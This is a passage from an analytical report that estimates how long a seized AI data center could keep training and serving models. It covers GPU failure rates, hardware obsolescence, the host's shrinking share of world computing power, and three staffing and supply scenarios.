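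Soviet engineers rewrote microcode to suit their own chips, but that approach wouldn't help much with a seized cluster either, because Nvidia's GPUs reject any firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed.

Making the simpler parts wouldn't increase the number of working GPUs, and stripped machines would supply many of those parts anyway. Copying would be most useful against a defect that every machine shares, because parts taken from other machines would have it too. For example, if the coolant hoses in every rack began to crack after four years, a local factory that could make better ones might save the whole cluster.

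## How fast a fixed stock of chips falls behind

Even a host that kept every GPU working would fall behind, because the rest of the world would keep buying newer ones. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so the host would pay more for each answer than its rivals. The host's share of the world's computing power would shrink as the total grew. Eventually, developers would design models that the host's chips run badly or not at all.

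The first two kinds of obsolescence leave the cluster doing as much work as before, but the third would limit what it could do. Old software could start to keep it from running new models after two and a half to five years. Memory would also be a limit, because a model that doesn't fit on a few GPUs has to be spread over many.

### Work per unit of electricity

The next table compares four generations of Nvidia GPU. The speeds are peak figures for 16-bit arithmetic, and efficiency is peak speed divided by the GPU's maximum power. The last column is derived from the test of second-hand GPUs described below.

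| GPU | Launched | Trillion operations per second | Per watt | Electricity per million tokens, 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.4 | 1.7 kWh |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 0.8 | 0.10 kWh |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1.4 | 0.06 kWh |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 0.04 kWh |

Rated energy efficiency rose by about 27 percent a year from the V100 to the B200. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds 34 percent a year for whole machines, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 40 percent for the best chips. At those rates, new chips would be three to five times as efficient as the host's after five years.

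A state could afford the extra electricity that older chips use. A 100,000-GPU site that draws 300 megawatts uses about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $146 million at a Chinese industrial price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rival with chips four times as efficient would do the same work for about $37 million. The $110 million annual difference is less than half of what the host might spend on replacement GPUs. Saving electricity would matter more if the host could easily get newer chips to run with the power it saved.

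### A shrinking share of the world's computing power

The host's share falls because its own GPUs fail and because everyone else's stock grows:

share(t) = share(0) × e^(−(loss + growth) × t)

Here *t* is the time in years, and loss and growth are continuous yearly rates. A stock that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the host loses 5 percent of its GPUs a year, the exponent after three years is −(0.05 + 0.69) × 3, or about −2.2, so the host would have 11 percent of its original share.

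Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth in total capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush to buy H100s in 2023.

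| Yearly growth of the world stock | Share left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 63% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 times | 48% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 2.5 times | 38% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 3.3 times | 29% | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The first row shows what might happen if the AI investment boom ended. Nobody can be confident that the world stock will keep growing 2.5 times a year for another five years, since that would make it almost 100 times as large.

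Repairs would hardly affect these numbers. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a host that lost no GPUs would keep 6.4 percent of its original share after three years, compared with 5.5 percent at the assumed failure rate. If GPUs failed as fast as Titan's older cards, the host would keep 3.5 percent.

The host's share of the world's AI chips would also be small to begin with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. At recent growth rates, the stock would reach roughly 35 to 45 million by December. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, at 253,000 H100-equivalents, would therefore start at about 0.6 percent of the world stock and fall to about 0.03 percent after three years.

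Most of the world's computing power is in the United States, so a host might prefer to compare its cluster with China's stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The same 253,000 H100-equivalents would be about 6 percent of China's stock, a large share for one site in a small country.

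For training a leading model, the size of the largest single site matters more. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024 and reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. The first part of Stargate UAE would therefore be smaller at opening than the world's largest AI data center was a year and a half earlier.

The share of inference could fall even faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth, which is for AI agents, with 2.6× growth in raw computing power. Newer systems have faster memory and better links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. However, some of the gain presumably comes from replacing H100 servers with rack-scale systems, which a host with GB300s would already have.

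A falling share would hurt a host that wanted to sell AI services abroad or compete with the leading developers. It would make little difference to a ministry that used the cluster to translate documents, because the cluster would translate as many as before.

### A year with 128 second-hand V100s

In the best test of very old GPUs on fairly modern work, a Cambridge-led team (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) built a 128-GPU cluster entirely from used parts and ran it for a year. They paid about $200 for each V100 in 2024 and about $32,000 for the whole cluster, roughly the price of one new H100. By March 2026 the same parts would have cost $22,000.

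Before using the second-hand cluster, the team stress-tested its GPUs and rejected the unsuitable ones. They also set aside about 13 spare GPUs, 10 percent more than the work required, based partly on Titan's survival record. They logged only one dead GPU, so the reserve was more than enough. The team's yearly failure rate of 6.25 percent also includes five failed CPUs and two failed network cards. The rate for GPUs alone was 0.8 percent.

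Memory was a bigger problem than failures. The team wanted to run a version of LLaMA with 70 billion weights, which Meta released in 2024. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, while each V100 has only 16. Serving software usually splits every layer of a model among several GPUs, which then have to exchange results constantly. The V100s' links are slow, so the team wrote a serving engine that gives each GPU whole layers instead. Each GPU passes its results to the next, in a pipeline of up to 80 stages. This needs only about 3 gigabytes a second between GPUs, about a hundredth of what the V100's links can carry. The CPUs handle the transfers, so the GPUs can keep calculating.

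The engine worked, but slowly. On paper, 128 V100s have nearly as much computing power as eight B200s and more total memory bandwidth. This table gives the cluster's speed as a percentage of what eight B200s would achieve:

| Workload | 8-billion-weight model | 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions, short answers | 45% | 4% |
| Short questions, long answers | 4% | 10% |
| Recorded chat conversations | 6% | 8% |

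The 45 percent result is an outlier and would be risky to plan around. The totals for 128 GPUs are also exact multiples of the results for groups of 4 or 16, so the team may have scaled up smaller measurements. That is reasonable for inference, where each group works alone, but it leaves out any delays from running many groups together.

The V100s used much more electricity relative to the B200s than the chips' specifications suggest. Cao and colleagues report carbon emissions, and dividing these by the emissions per kilowatt-hour gives about 1.7 kWh per million tokens for the V100s running the 70-billion-weight model on long questions. A B200 server used about a fortieth of that, although the specifications suggest only a fivefold difference in efficiency. With long answers, the V100s used 16 times as much electricity as the B200s. The real gap could be larger, because the figures imply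 that each V100 drew only about 60 watts, a fifth of its maximum.

Part of the difference comes from software, since the B200s ran a mature serving engine and the V100s ran a custom one. But the A100 used only about two and a half times as much electricity as the B200, close to what the specifications suggest, even though it ran much older software. So efficiency seems to decline gradually, then drop sharply once the model no longer fits comfortably on a few GPUs.

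A GB300-class GPU has 18 times as much memory as these V100s, and a full rack has about 20,000 gigabytes. One rack could hold a model with 10 trillion weights at one byte each and still have half its memory free for working space. Ordinary models would probably take many years to outgrow the host's racks, though the very largest might do so sooner.

Cao and colleagues recommend old GPUs for inference but not for large training runs, partly because training needs faster links. A host would probably make the same choice as its cluster aged.

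### What an old GPU is worth

Resale prices make GPUs look much shorter-lived than this experiment does. A V100 cost about $10,000 at launch and $60 by March 2026, a fall of 99.4 percent. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell 84 percent, from $12,000 to $1,900.

Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of prices, and both curves show the GPU losing a larger percentage of its price each year as it ages. But the curves are based on few data points. If the A100 followed its curve until March 2028, when it would be as old as the V100 was in March 2026, it would sell for about $10. That seems too low for a GPU with more than twice the V100's computing power.

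The V100's price fell so far because buyers could choose something better, but a cut-off host often wouldn't have that choice. Rental prices are a better guide to when a GPU stops being worth running. H100s rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At the Chinese electricity price, an H100 that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, costs about 8 cents an hour to power. The rent would have to fall by more than 95 percent before the electricity cost more than the GPU earned.

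Old chips compare better with new ones where electricity is cheap. Over three years at the Chinese electricity price, the V100 cluster's GPUs and electricity cost $0.12 to $0.16 per million tokens on the 70-billion-weight model, compared with $0.17 for new B200s. At the American price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same costs were $0.26 for the V100s and $0.18 for the B200s. One American company charged customers $0.88 per million tokens for a similar model, well above all of these costs.

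Accountants disagree about how long GPUs last. Companies spread a server's cost over its expected life, so a longer estimate raises the profit they report each year. In early 2025, Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that companies buying chips with a two-to-three-year product cycle should not be lengthening these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, but calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy".

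That dispute is mostly about whether GPUs will earn back what their owners paid. A host that had seized a cluster could ignore the purchase price and keep using the GPUs as long as their work was worth more than the electricity, staff and repairs. So even if Burry is right about the cloud companies' profits, the host's GPUs could still be useful after three years.

A host that could buy on ordinary second-hand markets would even benefit from falling prices. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500, compared with $50,000 on the Chinese black market in 2025. The 12,500 H100s needed to make up for a year's losses at a 100,000-GPU site would then cost about $230 million instead of roughly $600 million.

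### Better algorithms on old chips

The cluster's usefulness depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Researchers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of computing, and many of these improvements work on old chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about one-sixth as much computing as it did a year earlier.

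At that rate, a cluster that lost 5 percent of its GPUs a year could do the equivalent of about 186 times as much training after three years:

6³ × e^(−0.05 × 3) ≈ 186

Small experiments suggest a much slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the host's cluster would be equivalent to about six times its original size after three years.

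The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Patel and Han studied only the first stage of training, used fairly easy tests, and trained their models with less than a millionth of the computing a leading model needs. *GATE* also warns that algorithmic gains may vary with scale. A large cluster might therefore gain much more than their experiments suggest, but only if the host could get the best methods and data.

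Algorithmic progress wouldn't restore the host's share. If everyone used the same methods, everyone's computing power would become more useful by the same factor, and the share formula would give the same result. If the leading companies kept their methods secret, the host would be worse off. At sixfold a year, a half-year delay would make each of the host's GPUs worth about 41 percent of a rival's identical GPU:

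6^(−0.5) ≈ 0.41

The host would gain absolute ability, and it could get much of that gain without training anything, since better open-weight models would run on the same GPUs. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Some of that decline comes from newer chips, which the host wouldn't have, but some comes from smaller models that perform as well as earlier large ones.

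### How long a leading model would take to train

Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, even some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications).

The time needed for 10²⁶ operations depends on the number of GPUs, their peak speed and utilization, the fraction of that speed that training achieves. A B200 can do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a GB300-class GPU is at least as fast. With 100,000 of them at 35 percent utilization:

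10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 1.27 million seconds ≈ 15 days

Humain's planned 27,000 GPUs would take 54 days, and 10,000 GPUs would take 147 days. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the major developers now use widely, could nearly halve these times.

Interruptions would lengthen a training run. At Meta's failure rate, an ordinary synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs would spend about 80 percent of its time training, so a run that would take 15 days without interruptions would take 18. At Reflection AI's rate, the same job would stop every 17 minutes and spend most of its time recovering. At that same rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would stop only about every three hours, so it should finish in a little over five months. A host that had lost nine-tenths of its GPUs could therefore still complete a training run of this size.

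The result might not be a leading model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more computation. He guesses that Anthropic's next very large model might need 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations for its first stage of training alone. That would take 220 days on 100,000 GPUs or six years on 10,000.

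Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations would depend on Anthropic's methods and data, which the host wouldn't have. If those made training six times as efficient as the best public methods, the host would need 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train an equally good model, or about three months on 100,000 GPUs. It would also need computing power for the many experiments that developers run before the final training run.

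The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If it continued to grow at that pace from 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026, the largest run would take the host's 100,000 GPUs 15 days at that date, 74 days a year later, and a full year by the end of 2028. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the host could match a December 2026 model in about 10 hours by the end of 2028, down from 15 days.

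## An estimate of how long a seized cluster would run

A seized cluster can lose capacity because parts die, or because working parts sit idle when nobody can log in to them, restart them or find the fault. The estimate below combines both. For each type of part, the stock changes every year like this:

change in stock = −(1 − share repaired) × failure rate × stock + outside supply

The site can run only as many complete machines as its scarcest part allows, and staff and software keep only some of those usable:

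working capacity = stock of the scarcest part × usable share

### Half-lives without repairs or supplies

If the host repairs nothing and buys nothing, the stock halves every 0.693 ÷ (failure rate) years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Published figures give very different half-lives:

| Loss rate | Where it comes from | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% a year | H100s replaced at Delta | 87 years |
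| 3% a year | Every GPU fault in Meta's 32,000-GPU job counted as a dead GPU | 23 years |
| 9% a year | The same count for Meta's Llama 3 run | 7.7 years |
| 30% a year | *GATE*'s figure for Titan | 2.3 years |
| 2% a month | IBM's average for crashed servers | 35 months |
| 5% a month | IBM's worst case | 14 months |

The 87 years can't be taken literally, because the chips would wear out long before then. The estimates vary mainly because the sources' definitions of a permanent failure differ. The 9 percent, for example, is based on 220 interruptions over 54 days that Meta attributed to GPUs or their memory, and many of those GPUs presumably worked again after a reset.

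IBM's figures are harder to dismiss because they include a lot of truly broken hardware. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month over two years. A main cause was failure of the board that holds the eight GPUs, and in most of those cases the vendor had to fix or replace the system. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules. The most common problem was a slow connection inside the server, which didn't crash it, and a reset fixed at least 95 percent of these cases.

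But IBM counts crashes per server, not per GPU. At eight GPUs per server, 2 percent a month is 24 crashes a year for every 800 GPUs. Even if every crash meant one dead GPU, only 3 percent of GPUs would fail each year, about the same as the ceiling from Meta's job. So the 35-month half-life applies only to a host that discards a whole server whenever one part fails.

### The site and its scarcest part

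The example site has 100,000 GB300 GPUs in about 1,390 racks. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's power draw at 2.12 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment, so the site would draw 212 megawatts, close to the first part of Stargate UAE. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing Meta site of nearly this size, with 83,000 GB200s in five buildings.

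The network is unlikely to limit how long the cluster runs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites a design with 292 switches for 8,192 GPUs. At that ratio, this site would have about 3,600 switches. At Alibaba's failure rate, about 22 switches would fail each year, and 97 percent would still work after five years without replacements.

GPU boards therefore run out first in this estimate. NVLink switch trays might run out sooner, but nobody has published their failure rate. If technicians can move two-GPU boards between trays, and 5 percent of GPUs fail each year, the site loses about 10 percent of its fully working boards a year. Switch trays would have to fail faster than that to run out first.

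### Three cases

In the abrupt-exit case, the foreign staff leave with the passwords, and the host has no spare trays. In the local-operator case, a company from the host country already runs the site and has the usual spares. The third case adds Chinese engineers and a steady supply of Chinese parts. Where an input changes over time, the table lists its value at six months, two years and five years.

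| Input | Abrupt exit | Local operator | Chinese support | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs that die each year | 5% | 5% | 5% | Assumption |
| Dead GPUs repaired | None | None | One-third | Assumption |
| Spare trays at the start | None | 2% | 2% | Assumption, from Lenovo's recommended minimum |
| Smallest piece moved between machines | Four-GPU tray | Two-GPU board | Two-GPU board | Assumption |
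| GPUs from outside each year | None | None | 5,000 H100s | Assumption |
| Usable share of working machines | 50%, 80%, 90% | 90%, 95%, 95% | 95%, 98%, 98% | Assumption, guided by *SIGMA* |
| GPU-years per interruption | 1.25, 3.3, 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Measured on other clusters |
| Minutes lost per interruption | 120, 90, 20 | 20 | 5 | Derived from other clusters |

The 5 percent is higher than both Delta's replacement rate and Meta's ceiling because GB300 racks are newer and have had more faults. The usable shares are mostly guesses. *SIGMA* reports that the share of Microsoft's new processors available for work rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last, but Microsoft's team had the system's passwords, which people who seized a cluster might not have.

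The repaired share could be higher than one-third, but some repaired machines fail again. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a cluster of several thousand GPUs, warns that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after a repair.

The interruption rate of one per 3.3 GPU-years comes from Reflection AI's GB300 run. For the first months of the abrupt exit, the estimate uses the highest failure rate reported for Meta's research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that failures there varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the highest rate is about one failure per 1.25 GPU-years.

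The time lost per interruption includes the restart, the repeated work and the slow steps afterwards. Reflection AI's job was interrupted about every 282 minutes, and the share of its time that counted toward the finished AI model implies a loss of about 88 minutes per interruption for most of the run and 23 minutes in the last few days. In the abrupt-exit case, the loss starts at 120 minutes, close to the median for automatic recoveries on the 504-GPU Korean cluster, and falls as the staff learn. The Chinese-support case uses five minutes, on the assumption that the engineers build something like Meta's system, in which healthy groups of GPUs continue while one group restarts. Meta's single full-scale test implies a loss of just under four minutes.

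### From interruptions to output

If faults arrive at random, and a fault during a restart forces the restart to begin again, the share of time a job spends on useful training is:

training share = e^(−R/M)

Here R is the minutes lost per interruption, and M is the average minutes between interruptions. For the ten-minute recoveries and 18-minute intervals that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the formula gives 57 percent, while their subtraction gives 44 percent. The formula's result is higher because two random faults sometimes come so close together that one restart deals with both.

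The local operator after two years shows how the pieces fit together:

- Complete boards, including spares: 1.02 × e^(−2 × 0.05 × 2) ≈ 0.835
- Usable GPUs: 0.835 × 0.95 × 100,000 ≈ 79,300
- Time between interruptions: 3.3 GPU-years ÷ 79,300 ≈ 22 minutes
- Training share: e^(−20/22) ≈ 0.40
- Whole-site output: 0.793 × 0.40 ≈ 32 percent

The next table gives all the results. 100 percent is the output of 100,000 fault-free GPUs for whole-site training and inference, and of 10,000 for training on a tenth of the site.

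| Case | Use | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt exit | Whole-site training | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| | Training on a tenth | 16% | 60% | 89% |
| | Inference | 49% | 72% | 70% |
| Local operator | Whole-site training | 32% | 32% | 30% |
| | Training on a tenth | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| | Inference | 90% | 88% | 75% |
| Chinese support | Whole-site training | 72% | 68% | 58% |
| | Training on a tenth | 97% | 97% | 97% |
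| | Inference | 96% | 97% | 94% |

The inputs are too uncertain for differences of a few points to mean anything, but whole percentages make it easier to check the arithmetic.

The local operator's whole-site training job would do no more than 32 percent of a faultless site's work even on the first day, with all 100,000 GPUs working, because it would stop every 17 minutes and lose 20 minutes of work each time. As GPUs die, the job gets smaller and stops less often, which makes up for most of the lost hardware. After two years, seven separate jobs of 10,000 GPUs each would do 62 percent of the faultless site's work, almost twice as much as one big job, but they couldn't combine their work into one very large AI model.

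A training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 GPUs would take 147 days without interruptions and about 165 days under the local operator. After an abrupt exit, the same run would take about eight months at the two-year level of performance. At the six-month level it would take two and a half years, so the host would do better to wait until its staff had improved.

After an abrupt exit, staffing would be the main problem at first. After six months, more than 97 percent of the GPUs would still work, but the host could use only half of them. By the fifth year the staff would have caught up, and the dead GPUs would matter more. Even then, about 33,000 GPUs would be in complete, usable trays. At this failure rate, the host would have enough GPUs for a 10,000-GPU job for about 11 years, if nothing else went wrong.

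Inference can continue after a GPU dies because the failure doesn't stop the others for long. Li and colleagues at Huawei describe a system for DeepSeek V3 that keeps answering requests after one of its chips fails permanently. In a test on 80 chips, it resumed in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. If the dead chip held the only copy of some of the AI model's sub-networks, the system could send their work to other sub-networks. Losing one thirty-second of the sub-networks barely affected accuracy.

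Similar evidence comes from daily use. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes a store of partly finished work spread across GPU servers. A server failed nearly every day, but users hardly noticed, because the software moved the data in advance or recalculated it.

In the Chinese-support case, the imported H100s add the equivalent of about 9,200 GB300s after five years, but only for inference.

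### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts with the local operator's five-year result and changes one input at a time. Each pair of results lists the favorable end of the range first.

| Input changed | Range | Whole-site training | Training on a tenth | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 89% | 75% |
| Minutes lost per interruption | 5 to 120 | 50% to 1% | 97% to 50% | 75% |
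| GPU-years per interruption | 9.5 to 1.25 | 46% to 10% | 96% to 74% | 75% |
| GPUs that die each year | 0.8% to 20% | 32% to 11% | 89% | 93% to 36% |
| Usable share | 98% to 50% | 30% to 22% | 89% | 78% to 40% |
| Smallest piece moved | One GPU to a tray | 32% to 24% | 89% | 75% |

For both kinds of training, the time lost per interruption affects the estimate most. It depends on software and skill, so a host could reduce it without new parts. The rate of interruptions has the next largest effect, and good staff can reduce that too. *BlueLM* reports that its team cut the daily failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by dealing with recurring faults, and it doesn't mention new hardware.

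The share of GPUs that die each year matters most for inference after five years, but it is also the number with the least evidence for the GB300. It hardly matters after six months. If 20 percent died each year, the local operator would still have 83 percent of full inference capacity at that point, whereas a usable share of 50 percent would leave only half.

If the host ran its GPUs below full power to make them last longer, some work would hardly slow down. Ardestani and colleagues found that cutting the GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts did not slow its memory, though cutting it to 800 watts slowed the memory by 15 percent. Calculations that depend on arithmetic speed slowed down with smaller power cuts.

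Assuming a constant failure rate is optimistic. If the GPUs aged like Titan's, with annual losses rising from 5 to 20 percent after three and a half years, the local operator's inference capacity after five years would be 60 percent instead of 75.

The 89 percent for a tenth of the site would drop sharply if the death rate were high enough. At a death rate of 20 percent a year, the local operator would have about 13,000 usable GPUs in complete trays after five years, barely enough for a 10,000-GPU job. After an abrupt exit, without board swaps, the same rate would end jobs of that size in less than three years.

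### Comparison with published simulators

Two results from other researchers' simulations of failures in large clusters are easy to compare with this method. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32,000 GPUs failing at the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, with hardware repairs taking three or five days. For 81 percent of a 15-day period, more than 0.1 percent of the GPUs were out of service. A simple stock calculation with the same inputs, starting with every GPU healthy, gives 82 percent.

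They also found that with 0.1 percent of GPUs dead, only 94 percent of the cluster was available to jobs that need intact groups of 64. The rule for scattered failures gives the same answer:

0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.94

At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, a host that can't repair anything would lose 0.1 percent of its GPUs in about a week. If it left every dead GPU in place, only about 4 percent of its 64-GPU groups would be intact after a year. The estimate assumes that technicians would prevent this by gathering working trays or boards into complete racks.

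Software could do part of that work. Arfeen and colleagues developed a method that lets a group with dead GPUs keep running on its remaining ones, processing a little less data so that it doesn't delay the other groups. In their simulation, a training job needed 16 spare groups of 32 GPUs to run without pausing, compared with 90 under the usual method. Their tests on real hardware were small, and they assumed that repaired GPUs kept coming back.

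*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a more detailed simulator with automatic and manual repairs, failed repairs and two pools of spare servers. Of the inputs varied in its example, a 4,096-server job, only the recovery time after a failure and the wait to free a spare server from another job had much effect on training time. The effect of recovery time agrees with the table above. The success rate of repairs made little difference, but repairs in the example took at most a few days and spares were plentiful. The input values were illustrative, so the example supports the method more than the numbers.

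Their simulator also treats some servers as much less reliable than others, unlike the estimate here. A host that found its worst machines and kept them out of large jobs could do better than the estimates in the tables. When Cui and colleagues left the worst GPUs out of their calculation for Delta, the average time between errors on a server rose from 67 to 190 hours. A similar improvement would raise the local operator's whole-site training after five years from 30 to about 46 percent.

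Another result from Cui and colleagues doesn't fit this estimate. They simulated an 800-GPU job in which each GPU had a 1 percent chance of failing per hour and took 40 minutes to recover, and concluded that the job needed 160 extra GPUs. At those rates, only about five GPUs would be out of service at a time, on average. Their simulation may include delays they don't describe. If those delays are real, a host would need a much larger reserve than assumed here.

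### Left out of the estimate

The estimate treats failures as independent, so it leaves out defects that every machine shares. Such defects may be fairly common. According to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework in almost seven years. A defect like Titan's weak resistors could raise a site's annual losses from 5 percent to 20 percent within months.

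Replacing only some of the bad parts may not help large jobs much either. Zimmer and colleagues report that after the laboratory had replaced about half of Titan's GPUs, large jobs still had most of the failures. The new cards were scattered among the old ones, so nearly every large job used some of both. The estimate also assumes that the host keeps the coolant clean.

War damage could matter more than years of ordinary wear. If a missile destroyed one of five equal buildings, the site would lose a fifth of its GPUs at once, as many as would fail in about four and a half years at 5 percent a year. Damage to a shared transformer or cooling plant could stop the other buildings too, though the host could probably replace that equipment.

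The effect of sabotage is harder to estimate. If a departing engineer erased the configuration, the host would be in roughly the same position as in the abrupt-exit scenario, and damage to the machines could leave it worse off. If someone disabled the GPUs remotely and the host couldn't reverse it, every figure in the results table would be zero, apart from the small contribution of any imported H100s.
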